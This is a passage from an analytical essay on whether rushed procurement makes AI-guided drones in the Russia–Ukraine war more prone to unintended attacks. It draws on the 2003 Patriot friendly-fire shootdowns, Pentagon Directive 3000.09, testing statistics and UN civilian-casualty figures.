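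By December, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute was describing AI-equipped drones as part of Russia's regular campaign. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports his comments to the BBC that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans, its long-range attack drones, against Kyiv. Lee said automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors. He expected Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to try to fit them with AI as well.

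## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: accidents after slow peacetime procurement

The colonel who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence thought that Russia was training its autonomous Molniyas over the city. The American Patriot air-defence system took far longer to reach combat. It was in development by the late 1970s, the US Army fielded it in January 1984, and by the 2003 invasion of Iraq it had been through several upgrades and an earlier war. During the invasion, it still shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both engagements were unintended, which makes the Patriot useful for judging how much protection years of development and testing provide.

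### How the Patriot decides what to shoot at

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer sorts them into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

The Patriot classified objects with rules that engineers wrote, not with machine learning. The criteria for each class included the object's flight profile and whether it answered a coded radio challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). A recognition program like the one on the V2U derives its criteria from labelled pictures. After an accident, investigators could read the Patriot's rules and identify the one that was too broad, which they cannot do with a trained network.

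The Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. He explains that the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and the software is much more likely to misidentify something.

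### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards the Ali Al Salem air base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

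Several safeguards had already failed before the symbol appeared:

- **Classification rules.** The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.
- **The Tornado's IFF.** Ground crew had checked it before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it answered a single challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the aircrew did not know to follow the procedure for a broken IFF.
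- **The battery's IFF codes.** The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Loading them might not have helped if the power failure had silenced that mode too.
- **Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
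- **Flight routes.** The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

The crew were the last safeguard, but according to the inquiry, the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

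The crew made the final decision, but they had almost no independent information to challenge the software with. Andrew Hoskins objects to human approval of drone strikes because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine, and his objection fits this case well. A minute is also much longer than the few seconds an FPV pilot may have to mark a target.

### The F/A-18

The second shootdown happened after commanders added a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The Patriot could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check each target again.

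A little over a week after the Tornado was lost, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the crews to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

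The interceptor was a PAC-3, which has its own seeker and destroys a target by hitting it directly. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead, an error that resembles a slipped target lock. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain what they had shot at.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The new safeguard depended on a word that he understood as "prepare" but that the software treated as an order to fire.

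The standby procedure was also less than two weeks old. The second accident therefore resulted partly from wartime improvisation, and the communications equipment was missing in the first because of hurried deployment. The Patriot is the best-documented example of accidents with a slowly procured autonomous weapon, but its crews were using it in a war that had just begun.

### Two errors among 41,000 flights

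The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported about 41,000 coalition flights in the war. Only nine ballistic missiles threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The Patriots therefore fired at 11 targets, two of which (about 18 percent) were friendly aircraft. Ding gives a higher share, three out of 12, by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The F-16 pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

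The error rate looks very different when measured per flight. The Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights. With about 60 batteries in the war, the Defense Science Board estimated that the number of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft was in the millions. If it was 2.5 million, the error rate was

2 / 2,500,000 = 0.8 per million.

Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even this tiny error rate meant that nearly a fifth of all engagements were against friendly aircraft. The hypothetical V2U example showed the same effect. The V2U's error rate is unknown, but software that looks for trucks on the ground almost certainly makes mistakes more often than once in a million.

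Testing cannot easily measure such a low rate. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon errs less than once in a million encounters, testers would need about three million encounters without an error, and a test range might provide a few hundred. Tests can still find the conditions that make errors likely, and the Patriot's testers had done this fairly well.

### Faults that the Army already knew about

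Most of the faults behind the two shootdowns were known before the war.

| Fault | Known before the war? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted IFF mode performed poorly | Yes, from many training exercises | Defense Science Board |
| The software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Yes, from operational testing, but the Army neither corrected it nor taught crews about it | Ding, citing Paul Scharre |
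| Automatic mode handled ambiguous situations badly | Yes, from studies before 1984 | Hawley |
| Neighbouring radars could create false missile tracks | Probably not; development would have struggled to uncover it | Ding |
| The Tornado's IFF could fail without a warning | Apparently not; it emerged during the inquiry | Ministry of Defence |

The Defense Science Board said that it "remains puzzled" about why the IFF problem had never led to a robust fix. Hawley partly explains the use of the automatic mode. When the Army fielded the Patriot, it issued guidance against using that mode, but crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not react quickly enough. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army came away confident in the system.

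In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper of the dangers of this confidence, but he says his arguments had no effect. The Army then cut crews' training and experience levels. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, but the training exercises and operational tests support its main point.

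One general described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that more automation often requires more training. The Army had trained crews through rote drills, which left them unprepared for the unusual cases in which they had to correct the software. This is relevant to Ukraine's half-hour courses for guidance modules, although a pilot who marks a target is much more involved in the attack than a Patriot operator watching a screen.

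Ding blames the procurement process. Under the waterfall model, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Soldiers try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Hawley told him that users had found one early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

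By this argument, slow development can leave a fault unfixed. In the 1991 war, a timing error in a Patriot's software let a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Specialists already knew of the error and had written a patch, but had not made it a priority. Ding contrasts this with flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers made several fixes within 12 hours using feedback from the people running the airlift. He concedes that this was one mission and that a failure would have had different consequences. A faulty weapon update can kill people, whereas a failure in planning software causes delays.

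The Patriot shootdowns show that testing does little good if nobody has to act on the results. Testing may still be useful, since case studies like this one leave out the accidents that tests prevented.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, nine years after the shootdowns. The 2023 version requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Developers must check that changes made after the initial tests have not weakened critical safety features. For weapons that use AI, they must also show that they can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Officials must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for further testing.

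Some Department of Defense rules address the kind of confusion that killed the F/A-18's pilot. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. An interface that met this rule should have warned that returning a launcher to ready would fire it. The services must also certify that operators have had training in what the system can do.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review. A later version with substantially different algorithms,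 targets or surroundings needs both reviews again.

The Patriot was involved in the best-known accidents with an autonomous weapon, but it would probably not need senior review. The directive exempts weapons that operators supervise and use against equipment, rather than people, to defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. Shooting down missiles aimed at a base seems to fit that description. The testing rules would still apply.

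It would not cover most of the Ukrainian drones described earlier either. Drones whose pilots choose the target are exempt as semi-autonomous weapons, while those that select their own targets would need both reviews. Under these rules, Ukrainian developers who retrained a module on winter footage would need new safety checks. Such checks do not appear in the published descriptions of Ukraine's approval process.

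The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing rules. If the United States were at war on Ukraine's scale, it could therefore field a self-selecting drone without either review and still comply with the directive, provided that it tested the drone.

Even full compliance leaves room for accidents, because the Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it gives no number. Hawley says that US air and missile defence has long had a rule similar to the requirement for human judgment, called "positive human control", and that developers treated it as met if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

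### Has Washington shortened the process?

Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Bigger changes to the directive may be coming. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update by early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have changed the directive without publishing the new version. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new doctrine says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets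 by itself. Tan found no reports of the United States deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no official statement ruling it out.

The Pentagon has been trying to buy drones faster. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced its Replicator initiative in August 2023, seven months after she signed the revised directive. Replicator was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The initiative and the directive are compatible on paper, because the testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, and a drone whose operator chooses the target needs no senior review.

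More recent efforts go further. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. In October 2026 Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

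These measures speed up purchasing and reorganise command. There is no public evidence so far that they have removed the testing rules or the senior reviews for autonomous weapons, though tight deadlines leave less time to act on what tests find. Rushing could be dangerous even for counter-drone weapons, whose targets have no crew. The Patriot crews thought they were shooting at missiles when they hit crewed aircraft, and US airspace, unlike Ukraine's, is open to airliners.

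### After the deaths

The British inquiry could examine the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, along with statements from American and British witnesses. Fourteen months after the shootdown, the minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the inquiry's summary was available (Caplin, 2004). The summary named the contributory factors and listed some of the inquiry's 12 recommendations. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command added further recommendations, including an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board published its summary 22 months after the shootdowns but kept the full report classified.

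The quickest change came during the war, when the US Air Force responded to the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this practically took the Patriot out of use, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. Ukraine would find it much harder to stop using a weapon that its front depends on.

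Army training now covers incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, that crews still moved on before they were fully proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software.

Official inquiries also tend to examine a weapon's operators more closely than its designers. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the official report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. A former RCA engineer said he had fought for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the crew misjudged. The Navy's inquiry did establish that the system had supplied correct altitude data.

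Russia has no known equivalent of these inquiries for its autonomous drones. After the gas station strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine had wreckage from similar drones but no access to the Russian crew or their orders. Ukraine's criminal case could establish guilt but cannot make Russia change the software. No published Russian finding about a mistaken strike appears in the accounts of the Lancet, V2U and Molniya. The closest parallel is the Lancet's target lock, which apparently improved after it failed in public. Russian developers have a strong incentive to fix errors that waste drones, but much less reason to fix those that kill Ukrainian civilians.

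Ukraine corrects faults more openly. Combat footage and crews' complaints can reach developers within weeks, much faster than feedback reached the Patriot's designers. But this feedback mostly concerns missed targets. The published accounts of Ukraine's modules, Hornets and Crimean tests mention no inquiry into a strike on the wrong person or vehicle, although both armies may investigate such cases privately.

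Mistakes that kill Ukrainian soldiers are more likely to prompt a correction than those that kill civilians in occupied territory, because the soldiers' units will want to know what happened, as the Royal Air Force did in 2003. The best available evidence of civilian deaths there would be the video that a Hornet sends back while its link holds. Ukraine could keep those recordings and a record of who approved each strike, and give investigators access to both.

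## Whether wartime haste makes an unintended engagement more likely

The Patriot went through years of tests and still killed three friendly aircrew. Ukraine and Russia have sent drones with much newer software into combat after far less testing. Neither has published how often those drones attack the wrong target, so any judgment about whether haste makes such attacks more likely has to rest on individual cases.

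### The cases side by side

| Weapon | Mode of control | Known testing | Scale | Documented failure | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones flown by radio or cable | Piloted | No published trials | Ukraine plans at least 3 million in 2026 | 57% of one team's sorties failed, mostly because of jamming | Many civilians; the share hit by mistake is unknown |
| Lancet-3 with target lock | Pilot-designated | None published | About 400 launches in September 2025 | Lock slipped from an armoured vehicle to debris | Nobody, as far as is known |
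| Ukrainian guidance modules | Pilot-designated | Makers' flights, short unit trials, state approval | 10,000 drones ordered in 2024, probably far more since | Lost locks; puddles mistaken for vehicles | No documented case |
| Hornet and Bumblebee | Pilot-designated on most flights, perhaps self-selecting on some | None published | Daily attacks on supply roads | None | No documented civilian case |
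| Ukrainian trials near Bakhmut and in Crimea | Self-selecting, by Ukrainian accounts | The flights were the tests | Ten drones near Bakhmut; Crimean number unpublished | Most of the ten drones unaccounted for | A couple of Russian soldiers, as intended |
| V2U | Reportedly self-selecting | None published | 30 to 50 launches a day in May 2025, by one estimate | Dived at vehicles near a market, perhaps on its own | Not established |
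| Molniya without antennas | Very likely no pilot; perhaps self-selecting | None published | Up to 10 launches a day towards Zaporizhzhia | Hit a building beside a gas station | Three civilians killed |
| Patriot, 2003 | Operator approval in one case, automatic mode in the other | Years of tests, with known faults left in place | About 60 batteries, 11 engagements | Shot down two friendly aircraft | Three aircrew killed |

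The aircrew killed by Patriots are the only people in the table whom a crew certainly killed by mistake, and the Patriot had the most testing of the weapons listed. But Britain and the United States could investigate the loss of their own aircraft, while a Hornet that hit a family's van near Mariupol might leave no record outside the unit that launched it. Investigators counted both engagements and errors only for the Patriot, so it is the only weapon in the table with a known error rate.

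### Four things that haste can change

In a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defined the risk of an autonomous system as the probability of a failure together with its consequences. He measured the consequences by "damage potential", the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. For a weapon that an army uses many times, the expected harm from one fault is

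error rate per attack × number of attacks before someone corrects the fault × harm per error.

Haste can affect all of these, and not always in the same direction. An army that halves its error rate but attacks ten times as often makes five times as many mistakes. People living under the weapon's flight path would then be in more danger, even though each attack had become safer.

Much of the growth in attacks has little to do with procurement. Both armies launch drones in huge numbers because the war is large and drones are cheap. If Ukraine had tested its guidance modules for another three years, its crews would have kept attacking with artillery and piloted drones, which also hit the wrong people. Haste therefore causes only the harm done by the untested modules beyond what those other weapons would have done in their place.

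Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, that weapons which replace soldiers make it politically easier to go to war, so there could be more wars even if each one were no worse for civilians. This is plausible for future wars, but it doesn't help explain errors in a war that was already under way when the drones arrived.

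### An example with invented rates

Suppose that an army rushes a self-selecting drone to the front and launches it 10,000 times, and that one attack in 1,000 hits something the crew meant to spare. The expected number of errors is

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10.

Another army spends 15 years developing an air-defence missile. It fires the missile 1,000 times, with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of errors is

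1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01.

The first army is almost certain to make several errors, while the second has about a 1 percent chance of making any. The first army's expected number of errors is 1,000 times higher. Its error rate, which testing can reduce, is 100 times higher, and it makes 10 times as many launches.

The gap in expected deaths is smaller than the gap in expected errors because each missile error kills more people. If a drone kills two people when it hits the wrong vehicle and the missile kills 200 when it hits an airliner, the expected deaths are 20 for the drone and 2 for the missile.

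| | Rushed drone | Slowly developed missile |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attacks | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected errors | 10 | 0.01 |
| Deaths per error | 2 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 2 |

The example flatters slow procurement, since the Patriot's two errors in 11 engagements are nowhere near 1 in 100,000.

How quickly an army corrects a fault can matter as much as the starting error rate. If the first army launches 10,000 drones every month and never fixes the fault, it makes 120 errors in a year. If its developers cut the error rate to 1 in 10,000 after one month, it makes 10 errors in that month and 11 in the rest of the year, or 21 in total. If they take six months, it makes 66. Even with the one-month fix, it makes far more errors than the army with the missile.

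### What it would take to know the rate

An army needs about 3,000 trials without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its drone errs less than once in 1,000 attacks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of that many error-free trials would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. If one trial goes wrong, the army needs about 4,700 in total.

The trials would be affordable. At $500 a drone, 3,000 trials would cost $1.5 million if every trial destroyed the drone, and a drone without a warhead can usually fly again. Three million FPV drones at that price cost $1.5 billion, a thousand times as much.

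Finding time for the tests is harder. At 100 trials a day, they would take a month, and a Ukrainian developer may have retrained the software on new footage by then. Armies could reserve test flights for major changes and run each new version on recorded video, which takes hours. The Ukrainian defence ministry already keeps a hidden set of images for checking models that analyse drone footage. It could add several thousand clips of civilian vehicles and set a maximum error rate for guidance modules too. Recorded clips can't show how the drone would have steered, but they would show which vehicles the software mistakes for targets.

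Trials also have to resemble wartime conditions. Three thousand flights over an empty range in July provide very little evidence about how a weapon will behave over a road with buses on it in January. Nobody could prove an error rate of 1 in 100,000 through trials alone, because it would take 300,000 trials without an error. Slow programmes therefore have to rely on engineering analysis, several independent safeguards and limits on where crews may use the weapon. The Patriot had all of these, but several failed together.

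### What too little testing leaves behind

Scharre cites industry estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code in ordinary software and, in some cases, 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing, roughly a hundredfold reduction. Most coding errors, however, would make a drone crash or miss rather than attack a bus.

Recognition software can also make mistakes without any coding error. Scharre describes experiments in which neural networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Researchers had made the images to fool the networks, so the experiments do not measure how often such errors occur over a battlefield. Still, a high confidence threshold is a poor substitute for testing, because the software may be very confident even when it is badly wrong.

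Testing helps most with errors like this, which recur under the same conditions. A wartime test programme will miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 flights, and a peacetime one probably will too. But a tendency to confuse vans with army trucks will appear within a few hundred trials if the testers put vans on the range. Ukraine and Russia may therefore be skipping the tests that need the fewest trials and would protect the most people.

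### One fault on thousands of drones

Scharre argues that many autonomous weapons could make the same error at once. Soldiers in the same situation make different decisions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Weapons running identical software will probably make the same mistake wherever conditions are the same.

If 1,000 pilots each have a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle on a given day, they will make 10 errors a day on average and almost never more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 drones share software that works perfectly except on one day in a hundred, when the first snow falls and every drone errs. They also average 10 errors a day, but they make none for 99 days and 1,000 on the other. A commander who saw only the first two months of results would probably conclude that the software was safe.

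Scharre writes that eight American F-22 fighters had a similar failure on their first deployment to the Pacific, when all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The F-22 was very expensive and developed slowly, so slow procurement doesn't remove shared faults, though this one affected eight aircraft rather than thousands.

The variety of their drones gives Russia and Ukraine some protection, because a fault in one company's model need not appear in another's. Dozens of Ukrainian guidance systems were in use by late 2025, partly because Ukraine, in its haste, bought from many small firms rather than choosing one design. The protection would weaken if the state standardised on the best module, which would otherwise be sensible. It is also weaker than the number of products suggests if many developers train on the same footage or start from the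 same open-source program, as the developers of the V2U and Molniya reportedly did with YOLOv5.

Single-use drones limit the damage too. In Scharre's comparison, a faulty autonomous aircraft can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while a loitering munition can hit only one target. A crew can stop launching once it learns of a fault, but by then it may already have dozens of drones in the air.

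### When nobody can call off the attack

Scharre describes an episode from the 1999 air war over Kosovo in which a working link let an American crew divert a weapon in flight. The crew had launched the remotely steered weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

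A pilot attacking a jammed target could not have saved the church. By the earlier figures, an FPV drone would have lost its link about 11 seconds before impact, eight seconds before the officer's command. A target lock would then have guided the drone accurately into the steeple.

Enemy jamming, rather than hasty procurement, cuts the link between pilot and drone, but haste affects what replaces it. Developers with enough time can add and test rules for aborting an attack. Those whose customers need drones next week will be tempted to leave such rules out, because soldiers notice when a drone aborts but seldom notice when it should have aborted and didn't. However, the same hurried system also brought fiber-optic cable to the front, which preserves the pilot's ability to turn the drone away.

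Scharre argues that people can stop a weapon from repeating an error, even if they don't prevent the first one. Operators were involved in both Patriot shootdowns in 2003, but they could stop afterwards. He notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and argues that a Patriot with nobody to halt it could have shot down many more than two that year. Once a Molniya without antennas is in flight, nobody can halt it. Its crew can stop sending more if somebody reports what the last one hit and the crew wants to avoid hitting it again.

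### Perrow's theory of accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. They are vulnerable because they are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator failed. In Scharre's retelling of Perrow, all of this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find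 the open one.

The Tornado was lost after several separate safeguards had failed, which fits this theory well. Perrow thought people should try harder to reduce failures, but that "for some systems it will not be enough." If he is right, slow procurement can reduce the risk of accidents with a system like the Patriot but cannot eliminate it.

An FPV drone with a target lock is a simple machine, with a camera, a small computer and four motors. When it goes wrong, the cause is usually plain, such as a bush that resembles a truck. It is tightly coupled in its last seconds, when the lock, dive and explosion follow one another with no time to intervene, but its most likely errors are ordinary ones that testing finds. By cutting testing short, haste probably adds more risk to simple drones than it would to a system whose worst accidents nobody can foresee.

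That will change if the drones begin to depend on one another. Groups that share detections, software that recommends roads to attack, and interceptors that react to incoming drones would add connections that nobody has tested together. As a warning, Scharre cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and helped push the Dow Jones share index down nearly 10 percent in minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no authority can halt two armies in the same way.

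### Rivals who cut safety to keep pace

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that military AI is not an arms race in the usual sense, since the Pentagon was spending only about 0.7 percent of its budget on AI research. He worries more that both sides may skip tests if each fears the other will field a weapon first, which he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. Both would be safer if they both tested properly, but neither wants to be the only one that waits.

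His best example comes from peacetime, so procurement can evidently be hasty without a war. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under pressure to meet the schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

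Political leaders sometimes ask for this trade openly. Lawfare, a US national security law publication, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." By alignment he meant that AI systems do what people intend. A country whose cities are under attack has a better case for accepting that trade than one at peace. But its leaders still need some estimate of both risks, and nobody has measured the risk of an unintended engagement.

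The war so far supports Scharre's argument only in part. When machine vision performed badly in 2024 and early 2025, both armies turned to cable, and rivalry did not force them to launch unreliable software in large numbers. But Russia later sent Molniyas without antennas over a city even though their software could not reliably avoid a building, and Ukrainian officials now cite Russia's lead as a reason to hurry. The pressure to hurry seems to increase once one side has software that works often enough to be useful.

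### Reasons to expect fewer accidents

Armies have a strong interest in rejecting weapons that miss. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities. He was writing about nuclear forces, where militaries have the most reason to be careful, but Ukrainian units behaved similarly. Many abandoned guidance modules in 2024 after poor results, and crews have tended to keep AI targeting away from the front line, where it could hit their own side. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that the risk of rapid friendly fire gives militaries a reason to keep people in the decision.

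But this interest protects an army's own troops and budget much better than it protects civilians. Horowitz also describes a cycle in which people often overestimate a technology at first, which makes them less likely to look for errors, and may underestimate it later. The Patriot's crews seem to have been in the overconfident phase between 1991 and 2003. Drone crews could be entering it now, as soldiers who learned the controls in half an hour see the locks begin to work well and stop checking them.

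Combat also produces far more data than a test range. Ten thousand launches in a month would exceed those of any peacetime programme, and developers can change the software within weeks. This rapid feedback is the best argument for haste, and it probably explains why target locks improved so quickly after 2024.

However, the data mostly concern missed targets, because few people on the launching side will look for a civilian victim. If the army in the invented example hears about one error in five, its 10 errors in the first month produce two reports, which a busy developer could easily dismiss as bad luck. Quick correction therefore reduces misses much more reliably than it reduces harm to bystanders. Each correction can also introduce a new fault.

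Small drones make short flights, many of them over ground that most civilians have left. An FPV drone flies 10 km in six minutes at 100 km/h, and if its lock slips off the vehicle a pilot chose in a trench line, there are few civilian objects nearby for it to move to. In those conditions, even crude software might cause very few unintended engagements.

The argument that these weapons fly where there are few civilians was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The Hornet flies to highways up to 160 km behind the front, and the Molniya flies into Zaporizhzhia. People also still live near the front, and those who stay are often elderly. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, said that half of the civilians killed in front-line regions in March 2026 were elderly, the Kyiv Independent reported. She said drones had hit some people while they were walking.

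Finally, common FPV drones carry small warheads of up to 1.5 kg, so a single mistake is unlikely to kill hundreds. By contrast, an error by a Patriot system can destroy an aircraft full of people.

The comparison is less reassuring for larger drones and vulnerable targets. A Molniya can carry up to 10 kg, and one killed three people without reaching the fuel tanks that its software was probably programmed to find. Small warheads also make errors easy to overlook. Governments would investigate a single accident that killed 200 people, but if a weapon killed two people on each of 100 occasions, the deaths might be counted as ordinary war casualties.

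### Human pilots as the comparison

Piloted drones have killed far more civilians than autonomous ones. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reported that UN monitors had counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Nearly all of those drones had pilots. In October 2026 alone, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

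Many of these were not accidents. The UN's bulletin on the earlier period found that Russian operators had deliberately targeted civilians, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* adds that the victims included people in cars, on bicycles and on foot. A pilot who can clearly see a cyclist has usually identified the target correctly, so such an attack isn't an unintended engagement.

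No reliable figure exists for the share of attacks that were deliberate, because investigators would have to know what each pilot saw and intended. That share greatly affects the comparison with software. If Russian crews launched 100,000 short-range drones in October, a number assumed for illustration, the 448 casualties would amount to about 4.5 per 1,000 launches.

| Share of casualties from deliberate attacks | Casualties from unintended attacks | Unintended casualties per 1,000 launches |
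|---|---|---|
| 25% | 336 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 224 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 112 | 1.1 |

If software attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 launches and each error hurt one person, it would cause slightly fewer casualties per launch than the pilots in the bottom row. On these assumptions, the 3,000 error-free trials described above would be enough to show that a drone was roughly as safe as the pilots. Software wouldn't need to be close to perfect to reduce accidental harm. But nobody has shown that any drone in this war is that safe, and the pilots' true casualty rate could be lower if crews launch more drones than assumed, or higher if monitors miss many casualties.

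Software could also reduce deliberate harm to civilians or make it worse, depending on which classes of target the army chooses. A drone that only recognises tanks will not chase a cyclist for sport, but one that attacks every vehicle would let a commander who is indifferent to civilian deaths act without a pilot who might refuse.

Recent UN figures are a weak test of whether guidance has made drones more dangerous for civilians. Short-range drones killed 66 civilians in March 2026 and 68 in October, while total civilian deaths rose from 211 to 372, so the drones' share fell from 31 to 18 percent. Long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of all casualties in October, and glide bombs killed 92 people, twice as many as in September. The figures show no obvious jump in deaths from small drones as target locks have spread, but two months are too few to show a trend, and the UN does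 not separate drones with guidance from those without.

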